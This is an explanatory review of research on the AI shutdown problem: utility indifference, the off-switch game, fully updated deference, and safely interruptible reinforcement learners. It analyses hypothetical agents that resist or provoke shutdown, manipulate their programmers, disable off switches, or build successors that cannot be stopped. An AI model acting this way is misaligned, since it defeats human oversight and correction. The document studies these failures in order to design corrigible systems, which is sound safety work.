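If shutting down is worth c points, the agent expects 8.1 + 0.1c from hindering, 0.9 + 0.9c from provoking, and 5 + 0.5c from the default. Hindering is better than the default when c is below 7.75, and provoking is better than the default when c is above 10.25. For example, when c is 6, the agent expects 8.7 from hindering and 8 from the default. When c is 12, it expects 11.7 from provoking and 11 from the default.

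The first two theorems in the paper state this in general. For any manipulation of this kind, there is a reward low enough to make hindering pay and a reward high enough to make provoking pay. The limits are

9 − (0.5 × 1) / 0.4 = 7.75 and 9 + (0.5 × 1) / 0.4 = 10.25,

where 9 is the value of the work after manipulation, 0.5 the default chance that nobody presses, 1 the cost of manipulation, and 0.4 the amount by which manipulation shifts that chance.

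In this example, any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe, but the range is that wide only because the agent loses 1 point by manipulating. If it loses 0.1 points, the safe range is 9.775 to 10.025, and if it loses 0.01, the range is 9.9775 to 10.0025. As the loss approaches zero, only a reward of exactly 10 remains safe, the same amount that the agent could get from its work. A more capable agent would presumably lose less by manipulating, so the designers would have to choose the reward more precisely as their agents improved.

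Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found this balance point in a simulated car factory. The agent running the factory earns 2 points for each new petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six time steps, people decide they want no more petrol cars and press a button, and from then on the agent loses 2 points for each new petrol car. The agent can give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press from 0.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5. The agent lobbied for a delay at every value below 2, for an earlier press at every value above 2, and not at all at 2.

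These calculations cover only some kinds of manipulation. Soares and colleagues pointed out that an action can make a button press less likely for good reasons, as when an agent takes extra care to make its subagents safe and this reassures the programmers. They also warned that an agent can manipulate people without losing any U_N.

### The correction term

Designers can't fix the reward at 10, because the value of the agent's work changes as it runs. If that value rises, the agent has a reason to prevent its shutdown, as the robot did when its task became more valuable. After a heavy loss, the agent might get the button pressed to collect the reward. The designers also may not know the right number when they build the agent.

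Soares and colleagues therefore had the agent work out the number for itself. If nobody presses the button, U equals U_N. If somebody does, U equals U_S plus a correction f(a1), which depends on the agent's first action, a1:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

E is the average the agent expects, and the vertical bar means "given". The correction adds what the agent would expect from its work if nobody pressed the button and subtracts what it expects from U_S if somebody does.

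Suppose a shutdown is worth 2 under U_S, whatever the agent does first. After the default action, the correction is 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent gets 10 with or without a press. After hindering or provoking a press, the correction is 9 − 2 = 7, so the agent gets 9 either way. Since the chance of a press doesn't affect the agent's expected utility, the agent has no reason to give up any utility to change that chance.

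The correction depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains the correction. This isn't circular, because the correction is the same for every second action and so can't change which of them is best. The agent's choice after a press depends on U_S alone, so the programmers can work out that choice before calculating the correction.

The paper proves that the resulting agent maximises U_S and shuts down after the button is pressed (Theorem 3). Before a press, the agent prefers whichever first action has the higher expected U_N given that nobody presses the button (Theorem 4), exactly as a U_N maximiser would if it were certain nobody would press it. If nobody does, the agent continues to maximise U_N (Theorem 5).

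The agent seems to meet every requirement except the one about successors. It shuts down after a press, pursues its normal work otherwise, and won't sacrifice any of that work's expected value to change the odds of a press. But Theorem 4 rules out manipulation only when it lowers this expected value, so the agent could still manipulate when doing so seems to raise it.

### Successors without an off switch

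Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when somebody presses the button. Suppose the extra work lowers U_N by 0.01. If the agent skips it, the machines will keep running after a press, which scores −1,000 on U_S.

| | With the safe halt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
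| Expected U_N if nobody presses | 9.99 | 10 |
| U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 9.99 | 1,010 |
| Total after a press | 9.99 | 10 |

The agent skips the extra work. It loses 1,000 points from the disaster after a press, but the correction grows by the same amount and cancels the loss. More generally, Theorem 6 shows that between two first actions, the agent chooses the one that scores higher on U_N, even if the difference is tiny and the action scores far lower on U_S. An agent that can rewrite itself would likewise drop its shutdown code if that saved it any effort.

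According to the entry on Armstrong's method in Arbital, an online reference work, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found this flaw. The entry also gives a rule of thumb for spotting similar ones: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". The correction subtracts the expected value of U_S to remove the agent's reason to cause a press, but this also removes its reason to care how a shutdown goes.

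A better formula of the same kind wouldn't help, because the requirements conflict. A true U_N maximiser would never give up even 0.01 points of U_N for a safe shutdown. An agent that must act exactly like one until somebody presses the button therefore can't work on keeping its machines stoppable. The requirement to maximise U_N "otherwise" needs an exception, and Soares and colleagues didn't know how large to make it. An agent that put protecting its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

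### The coin and the arm

The other failure appears once the agent can link the button to events it cares about. In a second example, U_N gives the agent 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the toss or first build a tiny arm that presses its own shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If it watches, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, there are two cases:

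- On heads, the button stays unpressed and the agent gets 10.
- On tails, the arm presses the button, and the agent gets U_S plus the correction. Together these equal the U_N that it expects when the button stays unpressed. With the arm in place, that happens only on heads, so the sum is 10.

The agent therefore expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 and builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and the arm only moves the bad result into the case where the correction compensates for it.

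This breaks the requirement that the agent must not cause a press. The agent can also break the requirement that it must not prevent one. If an arm already exists that presses the button on heads, the button stays unpressed only on tails, and the agent expects a utility of 0. Removing the arm raises this to 5, so the agent removes it.

A lottery shows how serious the fault can be. Suppose a ticket costs 1 point and has a one in ten million chance of winning 1,000,000. The agent buys the ticket and arranges for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. Given that nobody presses the button, the ticket has certainly won, so the agent values the plan at 999,999 points. In reality, it will almost certainly lose the point and shut down. The Arbital entry calls a button used this way an "outcome pump" or "improbability drive".

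The agent might also use people instead of the arm. If the programmers tend to press the button after the agent gets what it considers very good news, it has an incentive to change them. It might commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that they press the button.

### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compared this behaviour to the advice of evidential decision theory. The philosopher David Lewis, who defended the rival causal decision theory, had criticised the evidential theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow explains that causal theorists say you should try to improve the world you are in, while evidential theorists say you should give yourself good news about it. Both theories weigh outcomes by probabilities that depend on the act, but according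 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the causal version requires this dependence to be causal, not just evidential.

Suppose a gene gives some people both a heart disease and a taste for staying up late, and late nights do no harm in themselves. Staying up late is still evidence that a person has the gene, so on a simple evidential calculation, people should go to bed early even if they would enjoy staying up. A causal theorist would reply that going to bed early doesn't remove the gene.

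The agent with the arm makes a similar mistake, because an unpressed button is good news about the coin even though it has no effect on it. But an evidential theorist who wanted heads would see no point in building the arm, since people who build such arms see heads no more often than anyone else. The agent builds it because U scores outcomes by what an unpressed button would indicate. The fault is in the utility function, and switching to a causal decision rule with the same U wouldn't remove it.

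*Corrigibility* suggested that counterfactual reasoning might repair this, but left the details to future work. A correction could compensate the agent for what it would have got if the press had not happened and everything else had stayed the same. If the coin landed tails, it would have done so even without the press, so the compensation would be 0. The arm would then be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, and any effort spent building it would be wasted.

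Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor later proposed a similar rule. It uses an operator from Judea Pearl's work on causation that sets the state of the button directly and cuts its links to whatever would normally cause a press. The Arbital entry on Armstrong's method records a worry that an agent following such a rule might misbehave because it can't account for real correlations between the button and other things, and so gives the actual world little or no probability. The forum post *a shutdown problem proposal* combines the same operator with subagents, and its agent acts as though no mechanism could cause a press.

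Counterfactual reasoning doesn't obviously help with the construction machinery. Soares and colleagues considered that failure the harder one to fix, because indifference depends on compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown.

### Armstrong's own version

Armstrong's own paper at the same workshop, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), widened the question from shutdown to any change of values. If an agent learns its values from people while it works, its present values give it a motive to influence what it learns.

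He illustrated this with the Cake or Death problem, named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that baking cakes is the right thing to do and a 50% chance that killing people is. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by its present values. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake (0.5) or cause three deaths (1.5). The average is 1, so it doesn't ask.

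The agent's mistake is to judge its future actions by its present values. If it judges them by the values it will have at the time, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. But if it can already predict the answer "cake", asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so it again prefers not to ask. Armstrong concluded that to avoid this problem, an agent must obey a rule he called "conservation of expected ethics", under which an agent that can predict how its values will change must have changed them already. The rule must also hold given any fact about the world, because otherwise a statement that mixes facts and values, such as "the harder option is the right one", can bring the problem back.

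Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that obeys this rule, so he returned to indifference. Suppose an agent maximises u and receives a signal to maximise v instead. As in his 2010 report, the result depends on a random process, which here has a tiny chance of blocking the signal for good. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

v − E(v | the change goes through) + E(u | the signal is blocked),

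plus a constant left over from earlier changes. Like the correction in the 2015 model, this takes away what the agent expects from its new values and gives it what it would have expected from the old ones. But the compensation depends on a blocked signal and not on an unpressed button. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent compares itself with the rare case in which the button goes down and the signal fails, where the coin still shows tails. The compensation is 0, and the arm gains the agent nothing.

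Armstrong proved that this agent maximises u until the change and v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. But the agent also fails to plan for the change. If it can do something worth 5 today or something worth 8 next week, and knows that its values will change tomorrow, it waits for next week because it plans as if the change will fail. Its values then change, and it does neither. Armstrong accepted that an indifferent agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now, and considered this a perhaps undesirable consequence of the design.

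Soares and colleagues objected that Armstrong's agent still acts as if it had false beliefs, and so takes bad gambles. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) later described the same effect in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. An agent that gets a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward. They listed this "effective disbelief" among the uses of indifference, since a designer may want an agent to ignore some possibility.

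With a shutdown signal, the effect could lead the agent to make bets that lose on average. Suppose the random process blocks one signal in a thousand. The agent offers somebody a bet on the next button press, paying 100 if the signal gets through and receiving 1,000 if the process blocks it. The bet loses 98.9 on average, since 0.001 × 1,000 − 0.999 × 100 = −98.9. But the agent plans as if the process will block the signal, so it values the bet at 1,000. It can't collect unless someone presses the button, so it also has a reason to cause a press.

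The two 2015 papers differ on whether Armstrong's version keeps successors stoppable. Soares and colleagues wrote that it does. Armstrong, citing their paper, was less sure. He wrote in a footnote that his agent might not be motivated to preserve the machinery for updating its values, or might create subagents without it, though he thought a small change might fix this. His formula supports the more cautious reading because it subtracts the expected value of v, so the agent expects no loss from an action that ruins its prospects under v.

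Armstrong and O'Rourke conceded a related weakness two years later. An agent that deleted the correction from its own program would neither gain nor lose expected reward, so it would have no reason to keep the correction. They suggested subtracting slightly less than the full expected value of the new reward, so that the agent would still care slightly about what happens after the change. But if the remainder is positive and the change depends on a button, the agent expects slightly more reward if the button is pressed, which gives it a slight reason to cause a press.

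### Where the 2015 paper left the problem

Soares and colleagues concluded that perhaps no simple combination of the normal utility function U_N and the shutdown utility function U_S could meet their requirements. They also doubted that anyone could write U_S. An agent that runs on one computer and has barely affected the outside world might shut down by saving its state to disk and turning off the power. Shutdown is harder to define for an agent in the middle of constructing a building. If it drops control of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of it must stay active for hours or days. If its instructions tell it to dispose of dangerous materials before it stops, it might follow them literally in a way nobody intended.

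*Corrigibility* ended by suggesting that a solution might mean "abandoning the utility maximization framework entirely", though the researchers didn't know what could take its place. Their model assumed an agent that maximises expected utility. If that assumption caused the trouble, researchers would have to question the axioms behind it, not just one formula.

### Later claims to have met the requirements

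Several researchers have since claimed to satisfy most or all of the five requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent several utility functions in strict order of priority, so that it maximises its task utility only after satisfying the safety ones. The paper includes a theorem that, in a single-step model, every optimal policy for such an agent meets all the requirements except the one about successors.

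Hudson claims to meet the same four requirements, with an extension for successors. The method first lets the agent refuse any shutdown or change of goal without penalty, so it has no reason to work on preventing requests. It then rewards each action according to how well the original goal would do if the agent took that action and refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent considers only this immediate reward. In the grid, it walks straight to the target because a detour to the button would lower its score, and it accepts any request on the way to earn the bonus.

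This reward also avoids the trouble with the coin. An agent that builds the arm and refuses to shut down still gets nothing on tails, so the arm doesn't raise its score. However, Hudson's guarantee has a gap, because the agent has no reason to avoid an action that prevents requests without any loss to itself. The designers therefore have to make sure that tampering with the channel always leaves the agent worse off.

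Holtman claimed more for an agent that computes the balancing correction when the button is pressed, an idea he credited to Armstrong. He proved that the agent meets all five requirements, including the one about successors, in a large class of simulated worlds where no force is strong enough to break its safety layer. Hudson thinks the design runs into difficulty when the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself or its shutdown signals. In 2020 Holtman described an agent that provably satisfies every requirement on the 2015 list but is still less corrigible than people would like.

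## Can an AI's uncertainty about what people want make it accept the off switch?

An AI that is unsure what people want can have a reason to leave its off switch working, because a person who reaches for the switch gives it evidence about what they want. This reason weakens as the AI becomes more confident or the person becomes less reliable, and it can disappear.

Soares and colleagues ended their 2015 paper by asking whether to abandon utility maximisation. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) at the University of California, Berkeley, kept it but dropped the assumption that the agent knows which utility function to maximise. They returned to Turing's remark about turning off the power and asked how hard that would be if the machine could prevent it. Their co-author Stuart Russell had summed up the difficulty as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

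### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to maximise the person's utility, but it doesn't know how much utility, U, its planned action would bring them. The person knows U, though they can't write down all their preferences. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act: the robot carries out the action without letting the person stop it, for instance by disabling its switch. The result is worth U.
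- Switch itself off: the result is worth 0.
- Defer: the robot announces the action and waits. The person either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational person allows the action if U is zero or more and presses the switch if U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to such a person is never worse than acting or switching off, whatever the robot believes about U. We can check this for each possible value of U:

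| | If U is positive | If U is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U (a loss) |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | U | 0 |

Deferring does as well as the better alternative in both columns, so its average can't be lower than the average of either. If the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better. It beats acting because it avoids the losses, and it beats switching off because it keeps the gains. Its advantage over the best alternative is therefore the smaller of two amounts:

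P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0].

If the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8, acting yields 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, switching off yields 0, and deferring yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Deferring is worth 4 points more than acting, so this robot would give up anything less than 4 points to keep its switch working, whereas the robot in the first example of the stop-button problem would give up the same amount to disable its switch.

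The result depends on the press giving the robot information about U. If lightning hit the switch half the time, regardless of U, waiting would yield only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, less than the robot would get by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this case to the indifference results of 2015. An agent gains nothing by waiting for a person if it treats their press as a random event unrelated to U.

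### When the person makes mistakes

People don't always press the switch at the right time. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch, because a toddler could hardly judge the driving.

Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, deferring then yields

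0.5 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.5 × e × 8 = 5 − 9e.

This is more than the 1 point from acting as long as e is below 4/9, or about 44%, so the robot would defer even to a very unreliable person. But the limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring | Defers if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 − 9e | 44% |
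| 75% | 5.5 | 7.5 − 9.5e | 21% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 − 9.9e | 4% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 − 9.98e | 0.8% |

A robot that is certain the action is good defers only to a person who never errs. If it is 95% confident, asking even such a person gains it only 0.4 points, so it would act without asking if waiting lowered its score by more than that.

The 2016 paper used a more realistic model, in which the person errs mostly when little is at stake. The person allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 5, they block the action worth 10 about 12% of the time and allow the action worth −8 about 17% of the time. Deferring then yields about 3.7. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

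σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is large when the robot is unsure of U and the person's approval depends strongly on it. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular formula for human error. It models a person who makes mistakes as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences. In this model, the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the person's chance of choosing correctly in each case.

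A confident robot has more to lose from a person who blocks good actions than from one who allows bad ones. Suppose the robot is 95% sure its action is good, and a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −8. Acting without asking then has an expected value of 9.1. If the person blocks 2% of good actions and allows 30% of bad ones, deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.98 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.3 × 8 = 9.19, so the robot defers. If the person instead blocks 30% of good actions and allows 2% of bad ones, deferring is worth about 6.64, so the robot acts. A cautious supervisor who often presses the switch just in case therefore gives a confident robot more reason to disable the switch than a lax supervisor does.

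Designers can't avoid this by making the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of each customer's preferences. If its designer programs it to treat the signal as noisier than it really is, the robot has a stronger incentive to wait but produces less value for the customer. This value falls faster when the robot has more actions to choose from.

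Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot shouldn't defer to a person who is irrational. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), there was still some debate about whether the approach's failure to defer in such cases was desirable or a flaw.

### The problem of fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised as an important limitation. With other sources of information, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the example, a robot that could learn by watching the person whether the action is worth +10 or −8 would expect 5 points without deferring. If it deferred to a person who errs at rate e, it would expect 5 − 9e points, so even a tiny error rate would make disabling the switch the better plan.

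Soares and colleagues had raised a similar objection in 2015, when they rejected uncertainty about utility as a route to corrigibility. They imagined an AI built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI would have an incentive to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist if people tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging them. The programmers made their mistake in the rule that tells the AI what counts as evidence of the right behaviour, and the AI isn't uncertain about that rule.

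Yudkowsky developed the objection in the web article *updated deference*, which named it the problem of "fully updated deference". Suppose an AI thinks one of three utility functions is right, and each is equally likely. A plan that suits one function scores 10 on it and 0 on the others. If people switch the AI off, they will pursue the right function themselves, less skilfully, and score 6.

- Guess now: 10/3, or about 3.3
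- Accept shutdown: 6
- Avoid shutdown, learn which function is right by observing people, then maximise it: 10

If the AI had only the first two options, it would accept shutdown. But the third is better than both, so an AI that can foresee it has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned anything.

Yudkowsky thought designers couldn't prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn any more, because the AI defers only if it expects people to pursue the right function. If they do, it can learn from their behaviour which function that is. If no observation could settle which function is right, the AI would maximise the average of the three, which amounts to having one fixed utility function.

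Full updating is harmless if it leads the AI to the right values, since people would then have little reason to switch it off, but the AI's rule for learning values might lead it to the wrong ones. Yudkowsky thought this likely for any rule that researchers knew how to write down, and pointed out that the AI would resist changes to the rule just as it would resist changes to a fixed goal. He wanted an AI that could conclude, from people's attempts to shut it down, that its reasoning would go wrong even after it had considered all the evidence, including those attempts, but nobody knew how to build one.

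### Russell's reply

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell treats the off-switch result as an important step towards "provably beneficial" AI. He answered the full-updating objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky, which Scott Alexander published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022).

Russell argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave every other goal a probability of zero at the start. With a broader set of starting probabilities, known as a prior, the AI would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more while it was unsure. He added that a small error would be tolerable, because if the AI maximised a function that gave people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably do much better than without the AI.

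Russell also applied the game to Yudkowsky's third option, "do nothing and keep observing." This is itself an action, so the robot would announce it and let the person object, unless it already knew what they would decide. Russell saw no problem with observing if it were guaranteed to be harmless.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops looking for evidence when it expects that more would not be worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. It can foresee that point and defend itself in advance. He also argued that a perfect rule for learning values would produce an AI that people never need to stop, but not one that would let them stop it. Alexander did not take a side. He thought the disagreement depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct.

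Russell's 99.9% measures the error by its results. Programmers make their errors in the code, where a tiny slip can have an enormous effect on the results. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already constructed a case of this kind. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game.)

### A sign error

In Carey's game, the AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the AI's program has a sign error and computes 2 + 52θ. The faulty AI then values the risky option at either 2 or 54, so it always chooses that option, whatever the person recommends. θ is 1 in half of these cases, so 5% of all games end in a loss of 50. These losses average 2.5 points per game, and the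 person can't gain more than 2 in any game, so the average result is a loss.

Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help. The AI treats the instruction as evidence about θ, but the sign error makes continuing look better than shutting down for either value of θ. The 2016 theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that the AI correctly infers people's preferences from what it observes.

Carey then considered an AI whose program forces it to obey the shutdown instruction. The person can recommend the safe option and shut down any AI that starts on the risky one. This yields 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty AI can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can instruct it to shut down, it takes that route, because it expects people to press the button by mistake occasionally. A large reward for shutting down makes even the sound AI shut down, so nobody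 gains anything. Armstrong's indifference method works if the detour leaves the AI slightly worse off but fails if it leaves the AI slightly better off.

Milli and colleagues had proposed a check for such errors. The robot obeys for a fixed number of steps and tests whether its model of the person predicts their choices. If the model fails the test, the robot defers from then on. Carey described a robot that can't tell a better action from a worse one and always performs the worse one. Because it treats the two as the same action, it sees the person choose that action every time, concludes that its model is perfect, and stops deferring.

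The example shows that the off switch may stop working when the designers have made a mistake, which is when they need it most. It doesn't show how often real systems would fail like this, because the 10% error rate is an assumption. Carey wanted a shutdown module that was small enough for engineers to verify and would work even if they had made serious errors elsewhere. The AI would also need to have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thought researchers could probably describe such a system within the Berkeley framework, but did not work out the details.

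### When the person knows less than the AI

Deference can also fail when the AI has the right goal. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept the rational person and the shared goal but assumed that each player sees only part of the situation. In their example, an AI helps someone delete files. The person knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

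| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person can judge only by the version. They refuse on 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average, so the overall average is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The players do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then yields an average of 1, and modern code yields an average of 2.5, since the person approves it only on 2.0. The overall average is 1.75, and no other plan does as well.

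Garber and colleagues proved that if the person knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss. If the AI knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking and to ask about the other, so the person can tell which type it has by whether it asks.

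The AI in these examples acts without asking because the person benefits, so nobody is worse off on average. But a person who sees an AI do this can't easily tell whether it has better information or the wrong goal.

### Why learning and deferring can come apart

The philosopher Sven Neth questioned the game's assumptions about how the robot reasons. The proof resembles a 1967 theorem by I. J. Good, the statistician who had hoped for a docile machine. Good showed that, under certain conditions, free information never makes a decision worse on average. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) pointed out that these conditions include maximising expected utility and being certain to update one's probabilities correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because the information could mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable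 in general, and an agent that thinks it might update wrongly will sometimes expect to do better by declining information.

Neth's other objection applies even to a perfect reasoner. Russell's book describes Rob, an AI assistant that might book an expensive hotel for Alice. In Neth's version, Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If her answer misleads Rob with probability ε, because he mishears her or she deceives herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

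Rob would still value hearing Alice's answer, provided he could ignore it. At an error rate of 2%, he would book even if she said no. Deferring to her would take away that option, so a reason to learn her answer is not always a reason to defer to it.

Neth accepted that Rob is right to book if his prior is reasonable, since Alice probably wants the hotel. But designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down. A mistake may also do more harm than an unwanted hotel bill. Neth borrowed another case from Russell, in which an AI plans to stop climate change in a way that turns the sky permanently orange. A robot that is confident enough would go ahead without asking.

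### What the approach still offers

The uncertain robot has a positive reason to keep its switch working, which the indifferent agent of 2015 lacked. The 2015 agent wouldn't give up even 0.01 points to keep its machines stoppable, while the robot in the off-switch game would give up almost 4. Neth also thought his criticism was compatible with the broad idea of teaching AI agents what people want as they go along, instead of giving them a fixed reward function.

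*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this kind shuts down whenever a vigilant person would ask it to, if four conditions hold. The agent must be able to work out what the person values, control whether it shuts down, and know what the person has observed, and the person must never request a needless shutdown. Carey's sign error violates the condition about values, the file-deletion example violates the one about observations, and people who press the button just in case violate the one about needless requests.

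Uncertainty may be necessary for an AI to accept the off switch, even if it isn't sufficient. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a robot that is certain of a person's preferences will disable its switch when that person is only boundedly rational. The paper recommends against building AI systems on machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty. Some researchers now combine uncertainty about preferences with incomplete preferences.

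## Can a learning system be trained to disregard interruptions?

Some learning algorithms can be interrupted any number of times without learning to avoid interruption, and others need only a small change to do the same. The proofs of this cover what a system learns from being stopped, but not what it does once it can predict that people may stop it. Later researchers extended the idea to agents that take their stop button into account when planning, usually under the names indifference or corrigibility.

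The agents in the 2015 papers use a model of the world to work out what they would lose if someone pressed the button. A reinforcement learner may have no such model. It tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that have earned the most. If people often stop it in one place, it earns little there and learns to stay away, even if nothing in its program represents a button or a person.

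Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator only wanted to keep it dry. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers chose the right rewards, so the problem comes from the operator's interventions, which the robot treats as part of its task. Deleting the interrupted trips from its training data would probably introduce another bias.

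### Interruptions as forced actions

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to override the robot's choice of action for a while, so that it looks as if the robot itself decided to stop. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- A rule, I, gives the chance that the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because an operator has sent a signal or the robot is about to go over a cliff.
- An interruption policy says what the robot does while interrupted, such as standing still or backing away.
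- A number between 0 and 1, θ, gives the chance that the interruption takes effect when the rule calls for it.

The chance that the robot takes a given action is then

θ × I × (its chance under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (its chance under the robot's own policy).

θ has to start below 1 because a robot that people always stop in one place never finds out what its work there would have earned. It rises towards 1 as the robot learns. One schedule that fits Orseau and Armstrong's proof sets θ to 1 − 1/ln t at step t. After a million steps θ is about 0.93, so the robot still carries on after about 7% of the commands to stop. That is a drawback in a safety device, and they left open whether θ could rise faster.

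Their definition of safe interruptibility compares the reward that an interrupted robot's own policy would collect from each moment on if the interruptions stopped with the reward that the best possible policy would collect from the same position. A policy is safely interruptible if, for every rule and every interruption policy, there is some schedule on which θ rises to 1 and the gap between these rewards shrinks to zero. A weaker version requires only the average gap to shrink to zero. Under either version, the robot ends up acting as though nobody will interrupt it again.

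### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms that estimate how much reward each action leads to in each situation. After every step, they adjust the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next action. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes.

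Suppose the warehouse robot is at the door. It can sort boxes for a reward of 0.6 or walk outside for no immediate reward. Once outside, it can carry a box for a reward of 1 or stand still for 0, but on half of its trips the operator forces it to stand still. The task then ends, and future rewards count in full.

| How the robot learns | Value of carrying a box | Value of going outside | What it learns to do |
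|---|---|---|---|
| Records the stop as a failed attempt to carry | 0.5 | 0.5 | Stay inside |
| Records the stop as its own action, uses Sarsa | 1 | 0.5 | Stay inside |
| Records the stop as its own action, uses Q-learning | 1 | 1 | Go outside |

Forcing the action keeps interruptions from changing the estimated value of carrying a box, but Sarsa still averages the forced stops into the value of going outside. Q-learning doesn't, because it uses only the value of the better outdoor action. Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa by updating it with a new action sampled from the robot's own policy, which brings the value of going outside back to 1.

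Their proofs for both algorithms assume that the number of situations is finite, that each can be reached from every other, and that the learner explores enough. They were unsure whether every learning algorithm could be repaired so easily, for example those that adjust a policy directly.

The robot trained with Sarsa is right that staying indoors earns more if the interruptions continue. Orseau and Armstrong proved that the policy that earns the most under interruption is not, in general, safely interruptible. To be safely interruptible, their robot has to disregard future interruptions, even if it is right to expect them.

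### The gridworlds test of 2017

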